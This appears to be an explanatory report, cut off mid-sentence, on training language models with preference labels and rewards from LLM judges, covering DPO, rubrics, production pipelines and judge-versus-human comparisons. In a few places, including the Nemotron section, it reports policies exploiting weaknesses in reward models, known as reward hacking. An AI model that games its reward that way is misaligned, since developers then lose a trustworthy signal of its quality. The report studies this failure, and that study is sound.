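# LLM-as-judge preference labels in production training: how widely they are used and which validity checks are missing

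## What is a preference label from an LLM judge, and how is it used in training?

Pretraining teaches a large language model to predict how a passage of text continues. A later stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Much of post-training uses comparisons, in which a labeller looks at two responses to the same prompt and records which one is better. That record is a preference label, and training on many thousands of them makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that labellers prefer.

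The labellers were originally people, so the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now also use an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to score a response or choose the better of two. The labels it assigns are called judge labels. They cost far less than human labels, and makers of both open and closed models train on them. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

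### From a prompt to a stored pair

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of judge labels in enough detail to follow one prompt from start to finish. In that prompt, a user asks what the consensus is on the best time to take vitamin D supplements.

The researchers kept a pool of 17 language models and drew four at random to answer each prompt. The four drawn for the vitamin D question included Falcon-40B-Instruct and LLaMA2-70B-Chat. Falcon-40B-Instruct wrote two sentences, which recommended taking the supplement in the morning or afternoon and consulting a professional. LLaMA2-70B-Chat wrote a numbered list covering mornings, sunshine, meals and routine, followed by a warning about overdoses.

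The researchers then used a prompt template to have GPT-4 judge the responses. The template for instruction-following, one of the four qualities assessed, defines a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (full compliance) and describes each step. The researchers filled in the user's question and all four responses, and GPT-4 returned a short rationale and a rating for each response. Falcon's response got a 3 for lack of detail, while LLaMA2's and that of a smaller model, UltraLM-13B, each got a 5. GPT-4 had also written one of the four responses, which it rated 4.

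The judge rated truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness in the same way, and the average of the four ratings became the response's score. If LLaMA2's average also exceeds Falcon's, the prompt and the two responses form a preference pair, with LLaMA2's response marked as chosen and Falcon's as rejected. Each prompt has four responses, which can be paired in six ways, so the dataset's 63,967 prompts could yield at most 383,802 pairs. The dataset has 340,025, presumably because tied responses are left out.

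A preference pair omits the judge's rationale and often how much better the judge rated the chosen response. The vitamin D pair, for example, doesn't show whether LLaMA2's response won because it was more useful or because it was longer. "Chosen" also means only that a response was rated better than the alternative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that every response in a comparison can be wrong and one will still be labeled "chosen."

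Many pipelines show the judge two responses side by side and ask it to choose A or B instead of giving a rating. Many also sample the responses from the policy itself or a closely related model, because models write differently and comparing responses from unrelated models is less informative about the policy's own.

### Three routes into training

Stored pairs can train a policy directly or train a reward model that then trains the policy. Both uses usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

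$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r^*(x,y_1)\big)}{\exp\big(r^*(x,y_1)\big)+\exp\big(r^*(x,y_2)\big)} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers $y_1$. The left side is the probability of that verdict. The function $r^*$ gives each response a hidden reward, a number for how good the labeller considers it, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the hidden rewards are 2 and 1, the labeller prefers the response with the higher reward about 73% of the time. The same is true if they are 102 and 101, because the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards.

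Nobody observes $r^*$ directly, so training infers it from the preference labels. In the statistical terms of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a judge replaces the probability that a human prefers $y_1$ with a proxy, the probability that an AI model prefers it. The rest of the mathematics stays the same, but training then infers the judge's reward instead of a human's.

**Fitting a reward model.** This is the older route. A reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, learns to give the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one by minimising

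$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $m$ is the winner's lead in score. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of stored pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over that set. Reinforcement learning follows. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training looks for the policy that achieves

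$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to each response. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards text unlike anything in the stored pairs, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

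**Direct preference optimization (DPO).** Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward model can go. The objective above has an exact solution: for any reward $r$, the best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then divided by a constant $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

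where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for $r$. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the stored pairs and nothing else to fit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_w=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}, \quad \Delta_l=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

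Here $\Delta_w$ is the change in the log-probability of the chosen response since the start of this stage, and $\Delta_l$ is the same change for the rejected response. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47.

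The gradient of this loss gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks contrary to the label. A mislabelled pair therefore gets more weight when the policy ranks it correctly.

The judge can also score the policy's responses during reinforcement learning, with the scores serving as rewards. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes an early form called direct-RLAIF, in which an off-the-shelf model supplies the rewards and no reward model is trained. In that paper, direct-RLAIF did better than the version with a reward model. One advantage is that the judge scores the policy's current responses, whereas a fixed set of preference pairs becomes outdated as the policy changes.

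Only DPO and reward-model fitting use preference data in the strict sense of records that one response was judged better than another. Live scoring produces rewards rather than pairs, so any count of pipelines that train on judge labels should list live judges separately. An auditor can have a person relabel a stored pair a year later, but can check a live score only if the developer logged both the score and the response.

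### Constitutional AI and UltraFeedback

The practice goes back to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking crowdworkers to label harmful text. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles to guide feedback from an AI model, and coined the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) for training on that feedback.

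First, the model criticised and rewrote its own responses using the principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. To produce the labels, they had the fine-tuned model write two responses to a provocative prompt. A second model, the judge, received the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the responses as options A and B. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The judge prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to each letter.

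Bai and colleagues used the judge's probabilities for the two responses as training labels. If the judge puts 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, these are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25, and the reward model learns to predict a 75% preference for A instead of 100%. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the judge reasoned in writing before answering, it usually settled on one response, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited these to between 40 and 60 percent, and the policy's responses became less extreme.

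The reward model for the first RLAIF model learned harmlessness from 182,831 judge comparisons and helpfulness from 135,296 human comparisons. Anthropic's methods have changed a great deal since then, and so has judging in general. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that judges now more commonly write out their reasoning before choosing, which makes them a type of generative reward model.

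UltraFeedback extended LLM preference labeling from harmlessness to general helpfulness and released the data publicly, whereas earlier labels had been part of a company's own pipeline. Cui and colleagues used the dataset to train a reward model. Their loss function required a wider margin between two responses when the judge's scores were further apart, which preserved some of the information lost in a simple preference pair. The dataset had more influence through DPO, a training method introduced a few months earlier in 2023, which needs little besides preference pairs. UltraFeedback provided a large set of them, and Lambert credits it with starting the wave of DPO models that followed.

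### How rubric scoring works

A constitution is the same for every prompt, so a principle like "Choose the less harmful response" helps a little with a question about explosives but very little with one about drug doses. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), from OpenAI, uses somewhat finer criteria. It starts from the kind of instructions that annotators get. For a request that the model should refuse, these might give a short apology with a statement of inability a 7, take off a point for each fault, such as a judgemental tone, and give a 1 to anything with disallowed content. The method breaks such rules into separate propositions about a response, fits a safety reward to them, and adds that reward to the score from a helpfulness reward model.

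Rubrics go further and supply criteria for each prompt. Their use grew in late 2024 and 2025 because reinforcement learning was producing strong results in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and developers wanted the same for questions that no program can check. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) places rubrics on the same scale as constitutions, but with the criteria fixed after the prompt is seen rather than before.

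Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard recipe. Each prompt $x$ comes with $k$ criteria. For a response $\hat{y}$, the judge decides whether criterion $j$ holds ($c_j = 1$) or fails ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that hold:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. One of their prompts concerns a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The textbook formula yields 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150, because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria:

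| Criterion | Category | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's own values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

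The weights add up to 5.3. A response that meets every criterion except the explanation and the optional remark scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. A response that applies the formula to the patient's values, recommends all 780 mEq without a warning, and meets no other criterion scores 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32. Some rubrics list faults and give them negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which a response that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of its weight, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

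In training, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, a small OpenAI model (GPT-4o-mini) judged them, and an algorithm adjusted the policy by comparing responses within the group. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser variant, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. This variant did best, beating a judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench figure should be read with some caution because GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in training, also scored that test. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions is better evidence that the policy learned more than how to get high ratings from that judge.

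Training with a rubric still relies on a language model's judgement. Language models wrote most of the rubrics in these experiments from reference answers. When the models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the trained policy's HealthBench score dropped from 35.9% to 32.0%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that changing the judge meaningfully changes the trained policy, even when the rubric is fixed.

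Most rubric work uses the scores as rewards computed during training, but some developers use them to rank two responses and store the pair for DPO. Those ranked pairs are judge labels in the strict sense.

### Reliability and validity

A judge can lack reliability, validity, or both. Reliability is how consistently it gives the same verdict when it judges the same thing again, and validity is how well the verdict reflects the quality it is meant to measure.

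Suppose a traveller has no scale and uses a tape measure to decide which of two suitcases is heavier. The measurements are reliable because they come out the same every time, but they are not a valid measure of weight. The traveller will pick the wrong suitcase whenever the small one is full of books, even after averaging ten measurements.

Several of the techniques above mainly address reliability. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score all four responses in a single prompt to reduce randomness, and they spelled out what each rating meant. Reliability matters because a judge that reverses its verdict on a second reading must be wrong at least once. But a judge that mistakes length for quality will do so on every reading, so its verdicts will look consistent. Lambert gives a similar rule of thumb that synthetic preference data has little noise but a lot of bias, and human data the reverse. Repeating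 the judgement reveals noise, but finding bias requires comparing the verdicts with something other than the judge, such as an expert's opinion or an answer known to be correct.

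## Which production training pipelines use these labels?

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and NVIDIA, which all make open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), have published accounts of training in which an LLM judge supplies part of the reward. Their judges mostly score responses as the model generates them, and are usually versions of the model in training. Among closed developers, Anthropic trained early versions of Claude on judge labels, and the coding company Cursor uses a judge in a way that fits none of the three routes. Developers have not disclosed how much of the training signal in their latest models comes from judges and how much from people.

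The best evidence of production use is the technical report that a developer publishes with a model, because it describes how the developer trained that model. A research paper may test a method that never reaches a product.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used its own model as a judge to give feedback on answers to open-ended questions, which no program can check. DeepSeek took a vote over several judgements, which raised the model's average score on RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, from 87.0 to 89.6.

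According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models, which output only a number. It instead prepared training tasks with rubrics and had a generative reward model evaluate the responses. The policy itself serves as this judge, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write responses and to grade them. The judge therefore changes throughout training, so early and late scores come from different versions of it.

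DeepSeek reports that this took "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations." In its account of the judge, DeepSeek doesn't say how many annotations there were or what they contained. They could be preference labels, corrections to the judge's verdicts or something else. "Minimal" is also relative, since ten thousand annotations would look small next to the number of human comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 work.

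The judge's scores affect the released model only indirectly. DeepSeek used them to help train specialist models, each for a domain such as mathematics or coding. It then used on-policy distillation to train the final model to imitate more than ten specialists. In this method, the final model writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each next piece of text towards those of the relevant specialist. No judge scores the final model at this stage.

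Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) described a similar arrangement a year earlier. For tasks such as creative writing, K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as a critic, comparing the responses in pairs and ranking them to supply the reward. K2 makes these preference judgements during training instead of reading them from a stored dataset.

Some of the critic's rubrics set out the assistant's general values, some aim to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot AI's data team wrote others for particular kinds of request. The company can make a rubric mandatory, but K2 otherwise weighs the rubrics against what it has already learned, so even a full copy of them would not show exactly what the critic rewards.

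Moonshot AI first taught K2 to judge by fine-tuning it on a mixture of open-source and in-house preference datasets. Its description of this step doesn't specify whether people or models labelled the in-house data. During reinforcement learning, the company kept updating the judge with results from tasks that have checkable answers. The aim was for better judgement on those tasks to carry over to tasks without checkable answers.

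K2's pipeline had at least four other uses for judges:

- An LLM judge checked simulated examples of tool use against a rubric, and only the successful ones entered the fine-tuning data.
- An LLM judge decided whether responses followed instructions too subtle for a program to check.
- A model trained for the purpose looked for factual claims that the source text didn't support, and its verdicts served as a reward.
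- A judge decided whether attempts to provoke unsafe answers had succeeded.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a much larger successor to K2, in July 2026. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across "general, agentic, and coding domains" but not how the company scored the tasks. K2's self-judging covered general tasks, so K3 may well have used something similar, but the abstract doesn't confirm it.

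### NVIDIA

To train its Nemotron models, NVIDIA builds a separate judge, a generative reward model called GenRM, and uses it in a stage it still calls RLHF.

For Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest model of its generation, NVIDIA trained that judge partly on human preferences. The data included HelpSteer3, a public set of comparisons by human annotators, and some of the votes from Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. NVIDIA also used a blend of synthetic safety data, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The judge's scores then train the policy, as in classic RLHF. NVIDIA chose a generative reward model because earlier research had found that this type handles unfamiliar responses better than a Bradley–Terry reward model, making reward hacking less likely.

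For its mid-sized model, Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA ran RLHF as the last of three rounds of reinforcement learning. The first and main round used tasks with verifiable rewards, and the second used software engineering tasks. NVIDIA's stated aim for the RLHF round was to improve instruction-following, robustness and overall interaction quality (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026). So a pipeline that includes a judge can still do most of its reinforcement learning in other rounds.

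*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which covers the largest model, gives the fullest account. It explains that as NVIDIA's policies became more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when it was smaller or less capable than the policy. Using a judge that reasons before scoring reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained. NVIDIA therefore built a new judge from the 550-billion-parameter Ultra itself and trained it on more data.

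NVIDIA (2026) published this judge with a model card in June 2026. The judge reads a conversation and two candidate responses. It gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, then gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is much better) to 6 (the second is much better).

A developer can also give the judge principles to apply. In the card's example, a user asks about the weather in Los Angeles. One response states that the assistant has no access to live data, and the other describes typical temperatures. The principle requires responses to include this limitation, which favours the first. A judge scoring only general helpfulness might rate the second higher. When there are several principles, the judge assesses each one before giving an overall verdict, and only the overall scores are used as reward. NVIDIA ran several rounds of this training, and after each round it looked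 for weaknesses in the policy and collected data to address them. It could change the principles without retraining the judge.

The card gives less information about human data. It describes the labelling method as "Hybrid: Automated, Human, Synthetic" for all 226 datasets together, which contain 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and are mostly pretraining text, and it gives no figure for preference labels. It lists the judge's preference data under synthetic datasets, even though the mix for Nano included two human sources. NVIDIA says this data is an updated version of a set it has already released, and it plans to release the update too. Anyone could then examine where the labels came from, which is rarely possible for a model of this size.

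Ultra's training, like K2's, used judges for more than chat rewards. An earlier GenRM chose the best of several responses from another company's model, GLM-5, to use as fine-tuning examples. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b checked mathematical solutions against reference answers, and 545,431 passed. LLM judges also assessed some of the instruction-following tasks. As at DeepSeek, the main chat judge was used to train a specialist model, one of more than ten that the final model learned from.

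### Anthropic, Apple and Cursor

Fewer cases are documented for closed models, and most are older or second-hand. Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI is still unusually precise. By its figures, the judge supplied about 57% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. That figure is too old to describe Claude today, although Lambert notes in *Lecture 7* of a post-training course that Anthropic still uses a constitution.

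In 2024, Apple used both human preferences and LLM judges in training the models behind Apple Intelligence. According to a summary of Apple's report in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, the company collected human preference data for reinforcement learning and used LLM judges to filter other training data.

Cursor's Composer 2.5, a coding model from 2026, uses a judge during training to write hints rather than to produce scores or preference pairs. According to Lambert, the judge compares the model's attempts at coding tasks with a list of common bugs. When it finds one, it inserts a hint into the record of the attempt, for example that a file has a different name. With the hint, the model predicts a better continuation, and training then teaches it to produce that continuation without the hint.

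### The documented pipelines side by side

The table lists these cases, but developers missing from it may also use judges. "Detailed" means the source explains how the judge works or how the developer trained it, and "brief" means a paragraph or less.

| Model | How judgements enter training | Judge | Human data mentioned | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude (2022) | Stored comparisons train a reward model | A separate language model | 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness | Detailed, in Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper |
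| Apple's models (2024) | Filtering of training data | Not named | Preference data, amount not given | Brief, in Interconnects |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Feedback on open-ended questions | DeepSeek-V3, with voting | None in the account of the judge | Brief, in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Live ranking; filtering of training data | K2 itself, plus other judges | Some of the rubrics; in-house preference data of unstated origin | Detailed, in *Kimi K2 Technical Report* |
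| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | Live scoring | GenRM | HelpSteer3 and Arena votes, used to train the judge | Detailed, in *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | Live scoring of a specialist; filtering of training data | GenRM built from Ultra; gpt-oss-120b | "Hybrid" labelling, no share given | Detailed, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Live scoring of specialists | The policy itself | A "minimal" set of annotations | Brief, in *DeepSeek-V4* |
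| Composer 2.5 (2026) | Hints inserted into the model's attempts | Not named | None in Lambert's summary | Brief, in Lambert's lecture |

Only the oldest entry clearly involves stored judge labels. The newer entries most often use live scoring, so any later check depends on what the developer logged.

Developers in the newer entries also tend to use in-house judges. Lambert observes that specialised judge models from academic research, such as Prometheus, are not widely used in documented training recipes. Leading models are already trained extensively in judging, so developers seldom need a separate judge. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each use their main model as the judge, while NVIDIA trains a dedicated judge from its own model. Many policies therefore learn from the judgments of a closely related model, which matters if judges favour responses like their own.

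### Why a count is difficult

Prevalence is hard to measure from technical reports because the names of training stages can mislead readers. NVIDIA's "RLHF" takes its rewards from a model. Moonshot AI describes three of K2's judges in a section on "verifiable" rewards, a term that readers usually associate with programs that check answers. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, some of the instruction-following tasks in a stage with "verifiable" rewards also rely on an LLM judge. A search for "AI feedback" would miss all of these.

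A yes-or-no count would also treat very different pipelines as the same. Apple's judges filtered data, while DeepSeek-V4's judge replaced the conventional reward model. The share of labels that come from judges would be more informative, but that share depends on what one counts. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 human comparisons, trains a judge on them, and has the judge score ten million responses. People made about 1% of the judgements, yet the judge learned its preferences from those people. The developer could truthfully describe its model either as trained almost entirely on AI feedback or as guided by human preferences.

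Behavior that a judge rewarded in one model can also pass to another through the first model's text or parameters, even if the second developer never runs a judge. NVIDIA trained Ultra's science and mathematics specialist partly on solutions generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose own training used a judge. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a later version of K2. A single technical report is not enough to trace this kind of influence.

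### How common is the practice?

Lambert, who has worked on post-training at Hugging Face and at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases open models, gives the most direct assessment. That work provided first-hand knowledge of the open recipes, but Lambert knows the closed ones mostly as an outsider.

In mid-2024, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that preference data was the only human part left in the new standard training recipe, since models already wrote better example answers than most people. Lambert estimated, from earlier published figures and rumours, that Meta had probably spent $10–20 million or more on human preference data for one final model. NVIDIA had replaced much of this human data with synthetic data in an earlier model, Nemotron 340B, but few people considered it as good as Meta's model. It was still unclear how much of the remaining human work LLM judges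 could take over.

By 2026, Lambert considered AI feedback the default, after some early debate about whether it worked. One reason is price. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more, and a label from a model such as GPT-4o less than one cent. An old rule of thumb for RLHF calls for about 100,000 preference labels, which would cost from $100,000 to over $1 million from people and less than $1,000 from an LLM judge.

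The other reason is that judges improved. Lambert puts the turning point at GPT-4 and considers Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo too unreliable to supervise training. Anthropic's 2022 work came before GPT-4, but its judge only had to decide which response was less harmful.

According to Lambert, frontier laboratories, the companies with the most capable models, still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and guard it closely. The exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, as Lambert writes in the textbook chapter on preference data. "Default" therefore means what a team tries first, and companies that can afford it may also use a large amount of human data without disclosing it.

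*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) makes a similar claim, calling reinforcement learning with "verifiable or rubric-graded rewards" a standard stage of post-training. That phrase covers both programs and judges, so it doesn't establish how common judges are. One of the two citations supporting the claim is to work led by Lambert, so the paper adds little independent evidence. Both assessments come from people who know the field well, but neither is a count. Surveys of how companies evaluate finished models can't provide one, because a company may use a judge for testing and never train on its verdicts.

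### Why open and closed developers differ

The documents provide fairly strong evidence that open developers regularly use LLM judges in training for tasks that programs can't check. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and NVIDIA, which compete with one another, each adopted the practice independently. They are too small and self-selected a group to estimate what percentage of open developers do the same. Some closed laboratories have also used judges, and Lambert's assessment makes it likely that most do, but the record doesn't show how much they rely on them.

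Part of the difference is real, because human preference data is hard to get without a large budget. In Lambert's account, a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks. Suppliers favour big customers and well-known names. The data also ages quickly, so a team that isn't ready to use each batch as it arrives may waste much of the money. Many newcomers therefore use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead.

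Closed laboratories have money, and some also have many users who can give feedback. A chatbot can show a user two responses and ask which is better, as ChatGPT has done, or offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Outsiders can't tell whether a company trains on this feedback or only uses it to compare models. Lambert suggests that the leading companies' advantage may come more from this kind of feedback and from knowing what people ask than from the labels.

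The rest of the difference may come from what developers can publish. Data suppliers' standard contracts often forbid customers to release the data they buy. A developer can freely describe a judge and publish its labels, but may be unable to disclose human data used alongside them. Public records may therefore make open models look more dependent on judges than they are. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model came with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preferences.

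Human work has also moved into writing rubrics and building tasks, which a count of labels would miss. People at Moonshot AI wrote rubrics for K2's critic. Companies such as Surge AI now sell sets of expert-built tasks for reinforcement learning, and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes training on five of them. One rubric can guide thousands of verdicts, so a pipeline with no human preference labels may still depend heavily on what a few experts wrote.

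## How do models trained on judge labels compare with models trained on human labels?

In most published experiments, a model trained on judge labels performs about as well as one trained on human labels and costs far less. But the experiments are small compared with the pipelines of DeepSeek or NVIDIA. In several, a language model also scored the results, or the two training sets differed in more than their labels.

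### What a fixed budget buys

Comparisons of judge and human labels usually use the same number of each, even though the main reason for using a judge is that its labels cost less. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead spent the same amount of money on each. They took three open base models that had only been pretrained (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and trained each on two tasks, answering users helpfully and summarizing Reddit posts.

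The human data came from existing datasets. The best helpfulness dataset was NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, and the summarization dataset was TL;DR, OpenAI's 2020 collection of human comparisons between summaries. For the synthetic data, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote prompts in the voice of randomly chosen personas, then wrote two responses to each prompt. A second model, Qwen-3-32B, judged each pair 32 times with the responses in random order, and the majority verdict became the label.

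Generating and judging a synthetic pair cost about one cent for helpfulness ($0.0102) and two cents for summarization ($0.0194), nearly all of it for judging. Writing the helpfulness data cost $15.56, while judging it cost $1,052.67 because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. Each vote cost about 0.03 cents.

The human price of $1.30 per pair is an estimate. The researchers divided the $60,000 or more paid to crowdworkers for an Anthropic dataset in 2022 by the number of examples. The estimate is near the bottom of Lambert's range of $1 to more than $10, and a higher price would widen the judge's cost advantage.

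At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. Banerjee and colleagues tested both sources at five budgets from $100 to $1,000, and tested human data alone at $13,000, which buys 10,000 pairs. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses and then ran DPO on the pairs. Another judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's responses with reference responses on 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

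On helpfulness, synthetic data matched or beat every human source at every shared budget. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 tier, while the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect extra pairs helped little because one small generator wrote them all and one judge labelled them. Models trained on HelpSteer3 barely improved at the shared budgets. At $13,000 they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

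On summarization, training on human data never produced as high a win rate as training on synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen could already summarize fairly well before this training, with a win rate of 41%. Its win rate fell to 20% after training on 230 pairs of human data, returned to its starting level after about 6,000, and reached 53% after 12,000, which would cost $15,600.

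The synthetic data also did better per pair on summarization, so its lower price alone doesn't explain that result. Most of its gain came within the first $100, which buys about 5,200 pairs, roughly half the number in the $13,000 human set. Either the examples themselves or the scoring must have favoured the synthetic data.

Combining the two sources didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between human and synthetic preference data, with 95% to 99% going to human data. For helpfulness, a 1% share bought about 12,700 synthetic pairs, while the other 99% bought 9,900 human pairs. In nearly every case, the average mix did worse than the better single source, and in several it did worse than both. With Llama on summarization, every mix scored between 52% and 56%. The mixtures were arbitrary, though, and the human labels covered different prompts from the judge's, so they couldn't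 correct its mistakes.

### Problems with the comparison

If the judge that assigned the labels and the judge that scored the models have similar preferences, the comparison is biased towards models trained on judge labels. The two judges came from different developers, Alibaba and OpenAI, which rules out the simplest case, a judge favouring models trained on its own labels.

The summarization prompts reintroduce shared preferences between the judge that labelled the training data and the judge that evaluated the models. Both prompts open with the same question, ask about coverage, accuracy and coherence, and tell the judge to give less weight to polished sentences. The models trained on synthetic labels were therefore in effect trained on the test's criteria, whereas the TL;DR annotators had worked years earlier from OpenAI's own instructions.

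LLM judges often favour longer responses, but the models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter ones, which Banerjee and colleagues take as a sign that length doesn't explain their results. This is convincing for helpfulness, where those models' responses averaged 82 tokens, against 288 for models trained on HelpSteer3. It is much less convincing for summarization. Under the scoring prompt, a summary must be concise to win, and one longer than the post should lose to a shorter, well-formatted one. Summaries averaged 92 tokens from the models trained on synthetic data and 213 from those trained on human data, so length could have helped the synthetic-data models.

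Two of the researchers checked the scoring judge against their own judgments on 50 comparisons per task. The judge agreed with them about as much as they agreed with each other, but 50 comparisons per task are too few to show whether its mistakes favour one side.

The summaries differed as well as the labels. Those in TL;DR came from models from around 2020, while the synthetic ones came from a model released in 2024. Since the first training step teaches a model to imitate the chosen responses, better-written responses would help even if the chosen ones were picked at random. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether a judge or a person labels better, though it is a good guide for a developer deciding which kind of dataset to buy.

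### Earlier comparisons

To isolate the effect of the labeller, a study must keep the prompts and responses the same and change only the labels. Google researchers did this in the 2023 paper *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took response pairs that people had already labelled, from OpenAI's summarization data and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label them again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the judge's, then used each to train a copy of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS. People compared the resulting policies, with three raters for each comparison.

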